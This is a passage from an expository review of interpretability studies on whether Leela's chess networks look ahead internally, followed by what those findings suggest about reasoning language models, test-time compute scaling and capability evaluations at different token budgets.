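T82 keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. A move's final score depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (its target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

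They tested this with activation patching, which works in four steps:

1. Change the puzzle slightly by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving one other piece. The change must reduce T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% but have little effect on the tiny network's preferences.
2. Run T82 on the changed position and save its activations.
3. Run T82 on the original puzzle, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
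4. Measure how far the log odds of the winning move fall. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).

The tiny network helps exclude changes that spoil the winning move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the move's target square.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the target of the first move. That effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

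The changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the target of the first move mattered most in the late ones. Both results follow from the network's design. But nothing in the design makes the target of the third move special, so its importance must come from what T82 learned.

### Attention heads and the probe

If information about h4 affects the choice of a move to g6, some part of the network has to carry that information from h4 to g6. In a transformer, the attention heads do this. T82 has 24 heads in each layer, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from every other.

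When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that brings information from the target of the third move to the target of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, although in most of the selected puzzles it was below 1.5.

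Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. They then blocked information flowing out of the target square of the third move, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, T82 could still compute that the rook can reach h4, but not what it would attack from there. Blocking this flow lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which had solutions longer than three moves. Blocking the same flow from a random square, or in the heads for other pieces, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use the consequences of the third move as well as the fact that it is possible.

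Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small model that tries to read the third move from T82's activations. The probe gives each square y the score

(U h(y)) · (V h(t))

Here h(y) is the list of activations for square y, and h(t) is the list for the target of the first move. U and V are tables of learned numbers that reduce each list from 768 numbers to 32. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction. On puzzles not used in its training, the probe predicted the target of the third move correctly 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of T82 with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the 92% accuracy couldn't have come from the probe alone.

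A probe shows that the network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI research, Jenner told Filan (2024) that subtracting the information found by the probe often made T82 play worse, but that other changes to the activations did similar damage. The researchers did not show that inserting a different future move made T82 change its first move to suit, which would have been much stronger evidence that the network plans around the moves it represents.

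### How far the result extends

These numbers come only from puzzles selected to have a forced line that T82 solves and the tiny network doesn't. A probe could hardly reach 92% in ordinary positions, where the opponent often has several good replies and the third move depends on which one they choose.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single weight in head 12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights together.

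Jenner told Filan that even among the selected puzzles, some showed almost no effect, though the effects were often large where they appeared. In the discussion of his account, he added that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. He guesses that some look-ahead always takes place but often makes no difference, because simpler rules of thumb already give the right move.

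Jenner and colleagues claim only that T82 uses look-ahead in some positions. Their results support this if "look-ahead" means representing likely future moves and using them to choose the current one. They studied puzzles with a single best line, so they couldn't test whether the network compares several lines.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer solutions and found some effect as far as the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth because both sides' moves are counted. The effect was small at that distance, and a probe did only slightly better on T82 than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what T82 can represent.

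The results also depended heavily on which of a puzzle's moves went to the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 was the most important head when the opponent captured on the target square of the first move and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Head 12 also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in the other puzzles.

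Some of this behaviour was the same at different look-ahead distances. If a sequence of squares made the third move important, a similar sequence later in the solution tended to make the fifth move important. This suggests that the network has a reusable mechanism rather than a separate pattern for each combination. There were exceptions, and the seventh move fitted the rule less well.

Cruz then looked for signs that T82 compares alternatives. This required puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves, and each move had a clear reply and follow-up. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met all the conditions. In these, disturbing the target square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to start the other line.

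A search that compares two lines would behave this way, but so would two competing patterns. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so anything that weakens line B tends to raise the probability of A, even if the network never compares them. The experiment does show that a future square in each line supports that line's first move. Head 12 also seemed to carry information along each line separately. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

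Jenner described an informal test of the same idea to Filan. In a few positions with two ways to start a winning attack, disturbing one of them left T82's evaluation high, but disturbing both made it fall sharply. This would be expected if the network's evaluation took into account that either move was enough to win. The researchers never published the test because they had no reliable way to find many such positions.

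### When the last layers override the solution

Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues applied T82's policy head to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranked first after an earlier layer but not after the last one. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

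The forgotten puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the single weight in head 12 again had a large effect in more than 10% of cases. T82 seems to have represented the winning line but played a different move.

T82 played a quiet move in 68.3% of these puzzles, while the correct move was usually a check or a capture and most solutions involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were biased towards safe moves. To test this, they scored each layer's choices with the king-safety and threat formulas from an old version of Stockfish, and found that the later layers did favour safety more. They then adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, T82 solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

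However, the adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the improvement must therefore come from a general push towards attacking moves, which work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before the adjustment.

The forgotten puzzles also show how an explicit search helps. In 97.0% of them, T82's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's move. A program that generated and compared both positions would usually correct the mistake. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in self-play, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the visits. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned from the right answer, so its mistakes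 come from what it generalised from other positions.

Reading the policy after each layer also shows where the playing strength appears. Playing the moves preferred after layer 11 gave a rating of only 1117. The rating rose to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after the final layer. The rise begins in layer 12, where head 12 carries information back from the third move, which would be consistent with look-ahead playing an important role. But the policy head was trained only on the final activations, so the earlier layers may contain useful information that it can't extract.

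### Tracing the choice of a move in BT4

The experiments on T82 examined a few squares and heads at a time. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* attempts to follow the whole calculation in BT4, a later Leela network. The researchers trained simpler components to imitate each of BT4's layers. These components consist of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". The researchers switched features off one by one and mapped which ones led to a particular move.

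Their main example is the mate in one that BT4's policy head misses, in which a queen captures a pawn on h7 with support from a bishop on d3. Several features represented the bishop's control of h7. When the researchers made the network represent h7 as defended by Black's rook, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The network's probability for the move therefore depended on whether Black defended h7, which determines whether the move works.

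They also found a likely reason for the mistake. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect. The researchers think the pawn made BT4 give too much weight to defense, much like T82's preference for safe moves. A search that tried the queen move would find checkmate with or without the pawn, so BT4 was probably weighing patterns against each other in this position.

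The study also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the two most probable moves in many positions. The overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap was under 2%, or about three features. Switching off a feature affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. The overlap shows that BT4 evaluates different moves largely separately, but it doesn't measure whether BT4 also works out what happens after each move, as a search would have to. Separate evaluation is also to be expected from the design of the policy head, which scores each move from its own two squares. The researchers do report individual positions in which the traced features include look-ahead like that in T82.

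### The case against learned search

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most direct challenge to these conclusions. It argues that everything Jenner and colleagues found is consistent with the network having learned multi-move patterns like the one for the knight move to g6. Learning such patterns takes many examples of each, whereas a general procedure for looking ahead would also work on new patterns.

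The essay's writer tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from positions in real games and which composers design to be hard to guess. From a collection of 193,704 problems, 1,895 remained after the writer removed those with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half. The writer then checked three things that should be true if it had found these moves by calculation:

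- Longer checkmates should be harder. In fact, Leela found the first move more often when the checkmate was further away.
- The value head should recognise a win when the policy head finds the winning move. Its average winning chance was about 40% in the checkmate problems that Leela solved and 30% in those it missed, and in the solved ones it didn't depend on the length of the checkmate.
- A forced win should count for more than the number of pieces. But when White was far behind in material, the value head gave White almost no chance of winning, even in problems where Leela chose the correct move.

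The result for longer checkmates may hold only for composed problems. On ordinary puzzles, BT4 failed much more often as the checkmate got longer. The essay suggests that short compositions have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer moves in which to show something beautiful.

The value head's low estimates are harder to reconcile with look-ahead. Both heads take the same final activations as input, so if the network had calculated a forced checkmate, the value head should usually have been able to use that result. But the forgotten puzzles show that the two heads' outputs can conflict even when the signs of look-ahead are present.

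Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. He thought Leela often chose the right first move because it looked natural, without identifying why it won. His own study had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles that the tiny network could solve. The essay's writer had considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that it selected problems neural networks are bad at.

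The two agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects that most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns. The essay's writer accepts that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally on look-ahead. But the writer also claims to rule out that calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's success, and Jenner thinks a set of very difficult problems can't establish this.

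In the discussion of Jenner's account, the essay's writer had proposed a better test. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but omit one type of checkmate from the examples for the second task only. A network that looks ahead could still recognise that type by following its own moves to the end, while one that relies on patterns could not.

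Jenner objected that a network might pass this test without looking ahead. He expected the network to generalise correctly if the missing type was narrow and the two tasks shared most of their layers. A broad category, such as all checkmates along the back row, would be a harder test, and he was much less sure of the result.

### What this means for experiments that remove search

T82's rating fell by 566 points, to 2292, when Ruoss and colleagues removed its search of 400 simulations and had it play from its policy alone. If the network also looks ahead internally, the experiment removed only the explicit look-ahead, so look-ahead as a whole contributes at least roughly 566 points. The figure is rough because policy-only play also doesn't use the value head. If the network doesn't look ahead, its policy-only rating comes from pattern recognition alone.

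The experiments on T82 favour the first reading for sharp tactical positions with a forced line. They measured the effect of internal look-ahead on single moves in selected puzzles, so they don't show how many rating points it is worth. That number could be small if most games depend on ordinary positions, or larger if a few tactical moments decide them.

A direct test would disable the internal look-ahead and have the network play a tournament without search. It would be hard to choose what to disable, because head 12 in layer 12 probably has other uses and Cruz found other heads that carry similar information. In BT4, features with similar functions appear in several layers, so removing any one of them usually has little effect. The test would underestimate the role of look-ahead if it disabled too little, and it would also damage the network's pattern recognition if it disabled too much.

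The network's internal look-ahead and the tree search can also replace each other. A short tree search would find many of the lines that the network represents internally, so disabling the internal look-ahead would probably weaken the engine less when it also searches. For the same reason, a network that looks ahead better should lose less strength without the tree search. Leela's newer networks seem to lose less than its older ones, which could mean that they store better patterns or that more of the look-ahead happens inside them.

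## What the results suggest about language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Developers can therefore put more computation into training the model or into each answer, much as an engine's developers can train the network longer or let the engine search more. Researchers call the computation used for answers inference compute or test-time compute, and several of them have used game engines to argue about what it can achieve.

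### Search and learning as the methods that scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on deep search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. Programs using search and self-play had similar success in Go 20 years later. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation.

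Stockfish became stronger when a trained network replaced its hand-tuned formula, which fits Sutton's argument. But Sutton compares search and learning with human knowledge, not with each other, so his essay gives no guidance on how to divide computation between them. His claim that search scales "arbitrarily" is also too strong when the network is fixed. MuZero's average Atari score stopped rising at around 100 simulations, and KataGo still lost most of its games to the loop attack with 10 million simulations.

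### AlphaGo Zero as amplification and distillation

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as an example of a more general method. The search amplifies the policy head by calling the network many times, and training distils the result back into the policy head. Christiano proposed using the same loop with a different amplifier. A question-answering system could split a question into parts, answer each part with a separate call to itself and combine the results, or it could "think longer". Training would teach it to give the improved answer directly, and the next round would start from a better system.

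Christiano was interested in safety. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a reward may leave out something that people care about. If longer thinking preserved a system's good intentions, the loop could make the system more capable without that risk. In reply, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the objection that a system made of well-intentioned parts might not be well-intentioned as a whole. Experiments on game engines can't settle this, since they measure only strength.

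The results point to a weakness in the comparison. Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's search as playing games out to see who wins, but a forum user called fig pointed out that the program dropped such playouts. It gets the true result mostly through training on finished games. In the discussion of his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than his general scheme. A game of Go has a winner even if both players are terrible, but a system that thinks longer about an open question may never find out whether it was right.

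Reasoning models also only partly follow the loop. Reinforcement learning mostly teaches them to write better, often longer, chains of thought rather than to answer without them. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, notes that accuracy and response length rose together while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero.

### Brown's case for thinking longer

Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, worked on the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, which relied on search. While at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, he told Imbue that developers were scaling up the training of language models but keeping the computation per answer fixed.

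In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown compared the history of language models with that of AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned from human games, as language models learn from internet text. It then used a large amount of computation during play, as reasoning models now do when answering questions. Its successors then improved through self-play, which has no equivalent yet in language models. Brown doubts self-play will carry over easily. In a two-player game such as Go, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but a subject such as mathematics has no opponent to defend against.

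Brown also thinks a model must already be fairly capable before extra thinking helps. He expects that reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Search likewise added almost nothing to DiffuSearch's baseline chess player, which had a poor value network. Thinking doesn't help at all with some questions, such as someone's date of birth when the model has never learned it and can't look it up.

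### How much training can inference compute replace?

In Hex, Jones found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used during play. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) collected similar estimates for other systems before reasoning models existed. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, developers could train with a tenth of the compute if they used 10 to 100 times as much for inference.

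Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, made a more recent estimate from many models' published scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ only about 14-fold.

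| Estimate | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 10 times | 14 or 25 times |

The first two rows give the largest exchange that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible by sampling many answers and selecting one. The exchange rate is about 100 to 10 in the second row. Checking answers with little compute doesn't improve the rate, but it makes a much larger exchange possible.

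Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is close to the one from Hex, though this may be a coincidence. It averages the ten best models in each range, which differ in training data, methods and release date as well as in training compute, while Jones compared networks from a single experiment. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, but it cites Jones as well as Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent evidence.

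Two papers from 2026 examine the exchange under more controlled conditions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends that developers who plan to sample many answers train a smaller model on more data than usual. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) recommends stopping training early and making up the difference with sampling, which saved up to 92% of the training compute without loss of accuracy. Their advice differs because the first paper keeps training compute fixed and changes the model's size, while the second keeps the same model and reduces training compute.

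As in Hex, whether it is better to add compute to training or to inference depends on how often the system will be used. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute. Extra inference therefore requires much less compute than extra training for one very hard problem, but may not for a product that answers billions of requests.

### The same model with more or less thinking

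The closest equivalent to varying an engine's simulations is to fix the language model and vary its token budget. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with recent models on several kinds of tests. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, by about 22%. Around 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

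Newer language models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, whereas in chess the stronger network usually gains less from search. Jones's S-shaped curves could explain this difference. Leela may be near the top of such a curve, and language models on long tasks may still be near the bottom.

In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released together, the benefit of additional reasoning depended on the task. The larger model had about nine times the training compute. Both models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and the larger one scored higher at any given number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token, possibly because the tasks were easy enough for it and left the larger model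 less room to improve.

### Reasoning about chess in words

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied how a language model learns to reason about chess. They started with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a general model that played too badly for reinforcement learning to be useful, so they first fine-tuned it on chess data. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on four tasks, such as playing a good move or choosing the best of five.

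Two kinds of fine-tuning data worked best. "Best Move" examples contain a position and the engine's top choice. "Best Line" examples continue for four to six moves, counting both sides, and end with the expected change in the engine's evaluation. Both kinds led to similar final scores, but reinforcement learning was more stable after training on Best Line. The strongest model trained on both and beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b on several tasks. It still played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3, perhaps because its training had emphasised positions from later in the game.

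After training on Best Line data, the model usually played the move its reasoning supported, but after training on Best Move data, reinforcement learning improved its play while the move often had little to do with the reasoning. The responses hadn't become longer, so longer thinking can't explain the improvement. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had already settled on a move and was writing a justification for it. If so, it was choosing moves much as a game engine's policy network does without search.

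Another language model judged whether the reasoning and the move agreed. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the move, even for the Best Line model, and the experiment didn't include a test that removed the reasoning and measured the loss.

The researchers also tried to teach search directly, using Stockfish to generate written accounts of alpha-beta searches with correct moves, replies and evaluations. Training on these accounts alone made the model worse. Most of the text was stock phrasing, and a small test model soon learned to predict 71% of its tokens almost perfectly, compared with 24% for Best Line. Training a model on descriptions of searches therefore doesn't necessarily teach it to search well.

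### Why shortening a chain of thought is a different ablation

A chess engine's search is separate from its neural network, so switching it off doesn't change the network's weights or the policy head's output. In a reasoning model, the same network writes the intermediate steps, reads them and gives the answer. Developers have trained it to answer after thinking, so if it does badly when forced to answer immediately, that may be partly because it has had little practice at doing so. Leela's policy head may have a similar disadvantage, but Miłosz and colleagues were able to test this, and a short period of training without search recovered little strength.

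As AISI notes, an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) uses tokens both to think and to do the work. A low limit might stop it halfway through writing a program, and the unfinished program may earn no credit, whereas Leela can stop searching at any time and still play its most visited move.

Repeated sampling is a cleaner experiment because the model stays the same and a separate procedure combines its answers. Brown cites Minerva, a language model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one, instead of sampling only one. The gain levelled off before 100 samples.

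*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when extra compute doesn't raise a model's score, it can mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the rules of the test gave it no way to use a larger budget.

### Capability tests with small budgets

A model's score on a test is a result for one budget, like Leela's rating with 400 simulations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers testing at a single budget good enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off early, but less useful if they are still rising at large budgets.

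AISI used time horizons to measure the size of the problem. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The figures below are for narrow cybersecurity tasks.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Models at the current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

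A token budget 20 times as large made the horizon six or seven times as long, or about 50% to 60% longer for each doubling. The smaller budget may look slightly worse than it should, because AISI seems to have counted the successes that came within each limit, and a model that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently.

Small token budgets cut off long tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

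The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to progress. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Despite this average improvement, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

Brown is concerned about tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He says developers usually run them for less than $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million on inference. That is at least 100,000 times as much, far beyond the 20-fold range in AISI's table, so the same trend may not continue. Brown proposes that evaluators project results to larger budgets, and in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* he calls for them to plot performance against compute instead of reporting single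 scores.

Expensive tests could also give early warning, because prices fall. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That 10,000-fold drop would be much faster than Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate of 73-fold a year for running a standard set of tests, which would bring the price down to about $13,700. But estimates of the rate vary enormously.

### The need to check answers

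The main reply to these arguments is that more attempts help only if something can recognise a good one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them will include at least one correct solution 87% of the time, and a program that can test each solution will find it. A majority vote will usually fail, because any wrong answer that appears in 5% of the attempts will beat the right one.

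AISI's results fit this explanation. The gains were largest where an agent could run its code or try out an attack, and an agent can't test its answers this way on HealthBench. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which extra inference helps more than extra training only if answers are scored well and the task is easy enough.

Game engines have the same limitation, even though their search uses the exact rules of the game. KataGo's search couldn't reliably stop the loop attack, because its value head misevaluated the positions.

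Brown argues that reasoning also works where answers are hard to verify. He points to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes long reports. There is no simple test of whether a report succeeds, but many people find them useful. This is good evidence that reasoning models can do such work, but it doesn't show how much worse the reports would be with a smaller budget. AISI made that comparison for code, and researchers have made it for chess.
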